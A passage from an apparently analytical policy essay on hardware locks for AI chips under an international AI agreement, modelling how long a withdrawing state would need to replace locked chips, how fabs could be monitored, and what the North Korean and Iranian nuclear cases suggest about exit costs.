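Each *L* is the number of years the state needs to supply one stage for itself. Suppose a state with near-frontier fabs could convert them in one year but needed five years to make its own high-bandwidth memory. If its accelerators could not use slower memory, its replacement time at the middle rate would rise from 3.1 to 6.5 years. Moving a second stage abroad would not lengthen the replacement time further if the state could recreate that stage within the same five years. The members therefore need to keep only one stage that is very difficult to recreate outside each bloc.

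That stage works best if it makes something the fab uses up. A state that already owns lithography machines can keep using them for as long as its spare parts last, but every new accelerator needs new memory. A fab that makes 500,000 H100-equivalents a year and holds three months' worth of memory could make only 125,000 more after supplies stopped. The members would need to limit those stocks, because otherwise a state could buy several years' worth before leaving.

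Members also cannot assume that a country lacking one stage of chip production will continue to lack it. China made almost no high-bandwidth memory when the controls on it began, but CXMT was devoting wafers to it within about a year. A member starting with a weaker memory industry would need longer, but members would still have to adjust the division of labour regularly for it to last for decades.

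The existing supply chain is divided unevenly. The United States and its allies control the key stages and could make accelerators without China, but China could not yet make comparable ones alone. An even division would require the allies to move an essential stage to China or a neutral country and close their own facilities for it. For years, the United States has tried to keep such technology out of China, and China has tried to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers.

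Both would also fear pressure while the agreement was in force. A bloc that controlled the memory supply could hold back deliveries during a trade dispute, much as a key-holder could withhold a licence. The damage would be slower than with a withheld licence, because the other side could keep running its installed chips and would only be unable to buy new ones.

A one-sided arrangement might be easier to negotiate. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries that follow international safeguards could import the most advanced chips. This would give importers a reason to stay in the agreement, but that incentive would weaken as they built their own fabs, and the agreement would not restrain exporters.

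### Watching for new fabs

Monitoring can keep a state from gaining a secret head start, although it does not make the fab slower to build. If the other members notice a suspicious fab one year into a three-year project, they have two years to stop tool deliveries, insist on inspectors or speed up their own preparations.

Large fabs are hard to hide because of the workers, water, electricity and machinery they need. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to watching for new fab construction. They think inspecting fabs and controlling equipment would take significant further work, and they give their lowest readiness rating to methods for verifying that new chips contain the required hardware mechanisms.

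Monitoring would begin with declarations. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a scheme in which states would regularly report where their AI chips and chipmaking machines are. Aarne and Petrie would add random visits to check that each machine is still on its registered production line. They also expect intelligence agencies to search satellite images for unexplained new buildings. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres.

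Inspectors could also test finished chips for sabotaged locks. If a fab slips *n* such chips into its output and inspectors examine a random fraction *p* of everything it makes, their chance of picking at least one is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one chip in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged chips and a 99 per cent chance with 5,000, assuming they could recognise the sabotage. A reserve large enough to shorten the replacement time would contain hundreds of thousands of chips, so a state could hardly build one undetected on an inspected line. It would need a concealed line, which Wasil and colleagues list as the way to evade fab inspections.

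The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a visit to its own fab. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence about the other, which is why the draft also lets both countries run independent verification programmes.

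Even good monitoring cannot stop a member from building a fab that the agreement allows. If a member declares a new phone-chip plant and lets inspectors in, the others learn about its capacity but have no violation to punish. They could reduce the threat only if the agreement already restricted that capacity. Members might also refuse inspections, since Wasil and colleagues expect on-site visits to raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty.

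### Giving notice and handing over equipment

Article XV requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also either move its advanced chipmaking equipment and its chip clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents to Council-approved custody abroad, or make them permanently unusable.

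If a state obeyed, this would lengthen the replacement time more than any other measure in the draft, because the state would lose its fabs and its unlocked clusters as well as its locked ones. A near-frontier chipmaker that expected to recover in three years would have to start again without foreign tools. Scher and colleagues think a country might take a decade or more to build the necessary AI infrastructure if the world had eliminated its AI chips and their supply chain.

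A state determined to leave would have little reason to comply with the handover duty, and if it refused, the duty would add nothing to the replacement time. The draft counts any chip made on a 28-nanometre or finer process as advanced, so the handover would include the equipment for making many ordinary phone and computer chips. To leave lawfully, the United States or China would have to dismantle much of its semiconductor industry. The other members would quickly see that the machines were still in place, but they could do little except impose sanctions or use force.

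The one-year notice period could help the departing state. If its licences continued during the year, it could start a fab on the day it gave notice and have only two years of the lead time left when its chips stopped. In the base case, this would cut the replacement time from 4.9 years to 4.1. The state could also spend the year buying memory and spare parts.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice, which would save the departing state only about three months in the same example. Finke's reason is different. If a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre for them, he thinks members should be free to resume development before that country can overtake them. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take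 12.

A four-month notice period would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. He also assumes that members cannot halt each other's AI through hardware. If members can do so with hardware locks, the trade-off changes, because a short notice period gives the departing state less time to prepare but also gives the others less time to negotiate. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and reversed the decision before the period ended, although it left ten years later.

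Members could remove most of a withdrawing state's advantage by restricting its supplies as soon as it gave notice. The Executive Council could already refuse to approve tools for such a state, and the agreement could extend this power to memory and spare parts. If losing foreign tools raised the lead time from three years to eight, a state that started building during its notice year would still need 8.4 years after leaving to replace its locked chips.

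This would not help against a state that had prepared before giving notice. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, required two years' notice. According to Finke, several parties had already violated it, in spirit or outright, before Japan announced its withdrawal. A fab with a three-year lead time gives a government a similar reason to start before giving notice.

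A fixed end date would make such preparation easier to plan. Finke recommends a five-year agreement with an optional two-year extension, but warns that AI developers who expect it to lapse could spend the final period preparing. With three years of lead time and two of ramp, a fab started on the day the agreement took effect could reach full output on the day the agreement expired, without the state ever giving notice.

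## Whether a cost that ends can deter withdrawal

An exit cost that ends after some years can still deter a state that expects its rivals to win the AI race before then. It is less likely to deter a government that can wait, particularly if the remaining members have agreed not to advance their own AI. Even if it fails to deter withdrawal, the delay it causes gives the other members time to respond. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran sought a delay for that reason.

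### Hirschman on cutting off trade

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed losses of this kind in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which drew on Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. He argued that any government can stop trade at its own border, which gives it power over partners that would be hurt by losing that trade. *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) summarises his argument as the claim that trade can create dependence, influence and even domination.

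Hirschman reasoned that this power depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, and on how long and painful its adjustment would be if the trade stopped. A hard adjustment can matter even when the permanent loss is small. Suppose a country sells all its tobacco to one foreign buyer. If the buyer stopped buying, the growers could plant other crops and eventually earn as much as before, but only after three bad years. The buyer can therefore extract any concession that would hurt the country less than those three years.

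The case for a temporary exit cost is that home-made chips will eventually replace the locked ones, but the other members have power in the years before that happens. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen (2026) describes Hirschman's "influence effect" as a state arranging its trade so that a disruption hurts its partners more than itself. Withholding a signature from another state's chips fits that description well because it does the signatories little harm. But a country that sees the danger can prepare in advance, which reduces the influence.

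### When breaking an agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie offer a small mathematical model of the choice. Two states or blocs have an agreement, and each can keep it or secretly break it. Once one side detects cheating, it abandons the agreement too and a race begins. The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of the agreement to a member while both sides keep it. It is set at 1, and the other values are measured against it.
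- U(W) is the value of winning the AI race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the side that breaks the agreement first goes on to win.

Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe. A cheater therefore gains only if it avoids catastrophe and also wins, and cheating does not pay when

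U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) · P(W|D) < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. Multiplying U(W) by 1 − P(doom) gives 1.35, so cheating is worthwhile only if a state puts its chance of winning, P(W|D), above 1/1.35, or about 0.74.

The value of 1.5 is a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might rate winning at between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would rate it near 1. For P(doom), Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They go higher because those answers allowed for the possibility that states would cooperate. The result depends heavily on both inputs:

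| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) | Chance of winning above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

One of the general results in the paper is wrong. Aarne and Petrie state that if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), the agreement is stable however likely the cheater is to win. The greatest temptation is for a cheater who is certain to win, so that P(W|D) is 1. Putting that into the inequality gives

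P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

With U(W) at 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 per cent and the published one is 67 per cent, so the agreement is more robust than the paper implies. With U(W) at 4, the correct threshold is 75 per cent and the published one is 25 per cent, so the agreement is less robust than the paper implies. At a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, which is above the published threshold, a party certain to win would still get 2.8 from cheating and only 1 from staying. The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. The 0.74 in the example comes directly from the inequality, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

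Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in their example drops from 74 to 68 per cent. A state that would find losing more acceptable is therefore harder to keep in the agreement.

### Adapting the model to open withdrawal

The model covers secret cheating, in which the first to cheat builds a lead before anyone notices. A state that withdraws openly gives up that surprise and, under a hardware lock, most of its chips. Redefining P(W|D) as the chance of winning after an open exit can adapt the model to this case.

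Suppose a state would have a 75 per cent chance of winning if it left with its chips running. Leaving is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 1.01, slightly more than staying. If years without chips cut that chance to 50 per cent, leaving is worth only 0.68. The drop to 50 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

The example also overstates how well the lock deters withdrawal, because the state starts out almost indifferent between staying and leaving, so even a small penalty would make it stay. If the state valued winning at 3, leaving would be worth 2.03 with its chips and 1.35 without them, and it would still leave. To deter it, the lock would have to reduce the state's chance of winning to below 37 per cent.

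Membership can also lose value. The model fixes this value at 1, which Aarne and Petrie note assumes a very equal agreement. States mostly leave treaties when something has gone wrong, for example because they think a rival is cheating or the terms have become unfair. With the lock, leaving is worth 0.68, so membership could lose almost a third of its value before the state would leave. Without the lock, the state would leave even if membership kept its full value.

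The lock deters withdrawal much less when two key-holders both have to sign, because an exit then stops both sides' chips. A state with better fabs might even improve its odds by leaving.

### If one side wins quickly

The best case for a temporary cost is that the AI race may not last much longer than the cost does. A simple extension of the model shows how much this matters. Let *H* be the number of years in which there is an even chance that somebody wins the race, and *T* the number of years the leaver spends without chips. Assume that it cannot win during those years, and that it recovers its original 75 per cent chance afterwards if the race is still open. With the same values as before,

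value of leaving = 1.01 · 2^(−*T*/*H*)

| Even chance that the race ends within | 3 years without chips | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 5 years | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 10 years | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 20 years | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

A five-year gap removes more than four-fifths of the value of leaving if the race is likely to end within two years, but only about a sixth if it is likely to take twenty. The real effect would be larger in every case, because a state that had missed five years of AI development would probably have a lower chance of winning when it returned.

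The race may be short. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Scher and colleagues think AI might then improve itself to well beyond human level within months or a few years. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With the leaders that close, a country that went several years without most of its chips could fall far behind.

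However, this argument works only if someone is racing to develop AI. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to hold AI development back for decades if necessary. If the remaining members kept to it after one state left, that state could rebuild its chip supply without falling far behind. The members could threaten to resume development, but then they would run the risk that the agreement was meant to prevent. A five-year chip shortage would therefore deter withdrawal better under an agreement that manages a fast race than under one that stops it.

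Locks may also come too late to deter anyone. By the estimates given earlier, they would be widespread on new chips only between 2032 and 2035, and the AI race could be over before then if the more pessimistic forecasts are right.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argue in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that AI could do so much harm that penalties imposed afterwards would be useless, so a regime has to prevent violations as well as deter them. A lock prevents some violations, since a locked chip cannot train anything, but it does not prevent them on unlocked chips or on chips the state makes later.

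### Governments that can wait

A patient government has less to fear from a loss that ends. Suppose membership is worth 1 a year. A state that leaves loses a fraction *c* of that for *T* years, then gains an extra *g* every year from then on. If it discounts the future at a rate ρ, leaving pays when

*g* > *c* · (e^(ρ*T*) − 1)

The table gives the gain needed when the state loses 20 per cent a year during the gap.

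| Discount rate | Annual gain needed, 5-year gap | Annual gain needed, 10-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 7% |
| 10% | 13% | 34% |
| 30% | 70% | 382% |

A government that discounted the future at 3 per cent a year would accept five years of losses for a lasting gain of just over 3 per cent, but few politicians are that patient. The losses begin within months of leaving, while the gain might go to a successor, so a leader facing an election or a possible coup may discount the future at a rate closer to the one in the last row. A secure ruler, or a government backed by a strong national consensus, would be closer to the first row.

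Patience also makes withdrawal more attractive only if the state eventually gains from it. If the other members keep adding chips, a state that leaves will probably still be far behind after it has replaced its locked chips, and no discount rate makes that attractive. It has more to gain if the others have capped their computing power, because it could then overtake them. Patience therefore threatens a strict agreement more than a loose one. But a patient government should also care more about a catastrophe decades away, which is a reason to stay.

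### Reasons to use the lock early

As a state builds its own fabs, the others lose power over it. In the base case, starting a fab five years before leaving cuts the state's loss by about two-thirds. The key-holders can foresee this and may want to use their power while they have it. The state has a strong reason to avoid drawing attention to itself until the fab is running.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon considers a rising state and a declining one that understand each other perfectly and would both rather avoid war. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but no one could enforce that promise. Fearon argues that the declining state may therefore attack now, even if it never expects to be attacked, because it fears the peace it would later have to accept.

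Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for this. Let Δ be the rise in one side's chance of winning a war, and *d* the fraction of everything at stake that fighting would destroy. If both sides are patient, the declining side prefers to fight at once when

Δ · (1 − *d*) > *d*

A shift in power of more than 11 percentage points is enough if fighting destroys 10 per cent of what is at stake, but the shift has to exceed 43 points if fighting destroys 30 per cent. Letting licences lapse would destroy much less than a war, so by this reasoning quite a small shift could tempt key-holders. They might, for example, demand that a member stop building a fab and withhold its licences if it refused. The comparison is loose because Powell's model treats war as a gamble that one side wins outright.

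Powell's result also depends on how fast power shifts. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding a fight. A fab takes years to build and ramp up, which leaves time to renegotiate at each stage. The risk of breakdown is greatest just before first production, when the other members' leverage is about to fall most steeply.

Fearon points to another way out, in which a rising state limits its own new strength so that nobody attacks it. He compares this to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make matching gains. A member building a fab could likewise agree to keep buying its memory from abroad, or let inspectors cap the fab's output. It would remain exposed to the lock for longer but be less likely to face a crisis over it.

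Fearon also doubts that fear of decline often starts a war by itself. He thinks German leaders' fear of Russia's growing army in 1914 made them more willing to take risks in a crisis that had other causes. Similarly, a shrinking exit cost would probably make disputes between members more dangerous without being their main cause.

The commitment problem continues after an exit. A state whose chips are idle and whose fabs are half-built is at its weakest, and its rivals know that it will recover. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. According to Powell, a state may also fight because deterring a threat forever would cost more than trying to remove it. Members facing decades of policing another country's chip industry might fight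 for the same reason.

### Dependence that everyone can see

The lock would be written into a treaty, so every government could work out how dependent it would become. Liu and Yang find that when relations between countries worsen, governments adjust their trade to gain power in future disputes. A member that expected disputes would have reason to start building its own fabs immediately.

Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* argues that dependence on chips is short-lived even without locks. It compares a chip to a generator, whose manufacturer has no say over what the owner powers, whereas a utility controls the supply. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both began on Nvidia's chips and moved much of their work to other hardware without any government telling them to. Chinese companies have a stronger incentive to switch, since Beijing has publicly warned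 them about the risks of American chips.

A hardware lock would give the supplier lasting control over chips it has sold, which an ordinary sale does not, but it would also give the customer a much stronger reason to find another source. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes such a reaction even among American allies. It argues that Washington's policy changes have made it risky for them to rely on AI systems they do not control, and links the growth of national AI programmes to this risk.

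China's record since 2022 suggests that such efforts speed up substitution, but that it remains slow. A state can avoid the lock more quickly by refusing to join, and the model gives a rough idea of when it would do so. Suppose a state would have an even chance of winning an open race, which makes the race worth 0.68 to it, and believes that the other members might one day misuse the lock and leave it with nothing. It should still join if it puts the risk of misuse below about 32 per cent. A state with a 70 per cent chance of winning would accept a risk of only about 5 per cent.

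The states whose membership matters most are therefore the hardest to recruit. A leading state with an 80 per cent chance of winning would refuse to join even if misuse were impossible, since racing is worth 1.08. It would join if it thought a race had a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 10 per cent, or if the laggards offered concessions, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. A milder lock that left everyday services running would make the risk of misuse easier to accept, but it would also reduce the penalty for leaving.

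### North Korea's exit from the nuclear treaty

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon three years and nine months later, in October 2006. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions within a week of the test and tightened them repeatedly over the following decade as North Korea carried out more tests. The sanctions did not reverse the decision. In September 2026, Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the country's nuclear status "absolute" (Park, 2026, *Kim Yo Jong slams IAEA critics*).

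North Korea's nuclear programme is still growing. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reported in November that the country had built an extension at its Yongbyon complex between mid-September and late October. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, has had no access to the country since 2009.

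North Korea's case is a reason not to rely on exit costs, since sanctions that have lasted for twenty years are a heavier penalty than most of those calculated here. But the sanctions came after the state had already gained what it withdrew to get, whereas a hardware lock would take effect within months. The sanctions also hit the economy in general. North Korea had its own reactor and spent fuel containing plutonium, so it could continue the weapons programme while its people suffered much of the harm. A lock would directly deprive a state of the hardware its AI programme needs.

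The gap between North Korea's exit from the treaty and its first nuclear test is about as long as a state with near-frontier fabs would need to replace its locked chips. The other powers spent much of that time in talks that failed to stop the test, which suggests that a delay does little good unless other states can use it to respond effectively. North Korea is also an extreme case, an isolated dictatorship that had little trade to lose. Governments that considered leaving the treaty but stayed are much harder to count, so judging penalties only by the exits that did happen understates their effectiveness.

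### One year's warning in the Iran deal

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers put an explicit value on delay. Its central measure was breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough fissile material for one weapon. The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, published that April, put breakout time at two to three months and said the deal would extend it to at least a year for at least ten years. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104 and its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300. If Iran broke the terms, the suspended sanctions would snap back.

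The year's delay was presented as time to respond, and nobody claimed it would make a bomb impossible. The Wisconsin Project's *What Does a One Year Breakout Really Mean* traces the one-year figure to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left the Obama administration. He said a year's notice would be more than enough time to destroy the facility. Secretary of State John Kerry later described the year more vaguely as an opportunity to respond.

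Critics disagreed about whether a year was the right length. The Wisconsin Project argued that new sanctions could not change Iran's mind within a year, so the deal depended on the threat of force. In an article reprinted by Derasat as *The Iran Time Bomb*, former CIA director Michael Hayden and two co-authors warned that a year might be too short even to act on a violation, because intelligence agencies could need months to confirm one. Crisis Group argued that it made little practical difference whether breakout took six months or twenty-four, because American aircraft could strike within days. It also observed that Iran had been less than six months from breakout for four years without rushing to build a bomb.

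A hardware lock compares well on this measure. Members would not have to detect an open withdrawal, and a state building its first accelerator fab would take about three years to produce a chip, or longer without foreign tools. That is enough time for sanctions to hurt and for members to negotiate, since they could offer to switch the locked chips back on. A state with suitable fabs already running might need only a year, which brings back the Iranian problem.

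The deal's later history shows how the time can be wasted. The United States left in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, it then had few options left short of war. The centre warned that more pressure without a diplomatic way out would probably speed up Iran's programme. Members who cut off a departing state's chips, tools and trade all at once could also be left with few options short of war.

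In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, but Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the IAEA was worried in November about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that it had never inspected. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Bombing the fabs of a state that leaves an AI agreement might likewise set it back several years but leave other states knowing much less about what it built next.

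Breakout time is also harder to define for AI. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that inspectors can estimate it for uranium from stockpiles and enrichment plants, but that nobody can reliably predict what an AI developer will achieve with a given amount of computing. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* notes that even the nuclear measure leaves out the time needed to turn the material into a usable bomb.

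One could measure the time until a state can finish a forbidden training run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, so 1,000 of them would reach the limit in about a month. In the base case, the state's new fab would make 1,000 H100-equivalents in about its first five weeks of production. The other members would have a little over three years before the first forbidden run, rather than the five years it takes to replace the whole fleet. A run a hundred times larger would need 100,000 chips for a month, and the state would have that many by the end of the fourth year.

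Even the three-year figure holds only if every chip the state owned when it left had a working lock. If 1 per cent of a fleet of 1 million chips lacked one, those 10,000 could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in three days.
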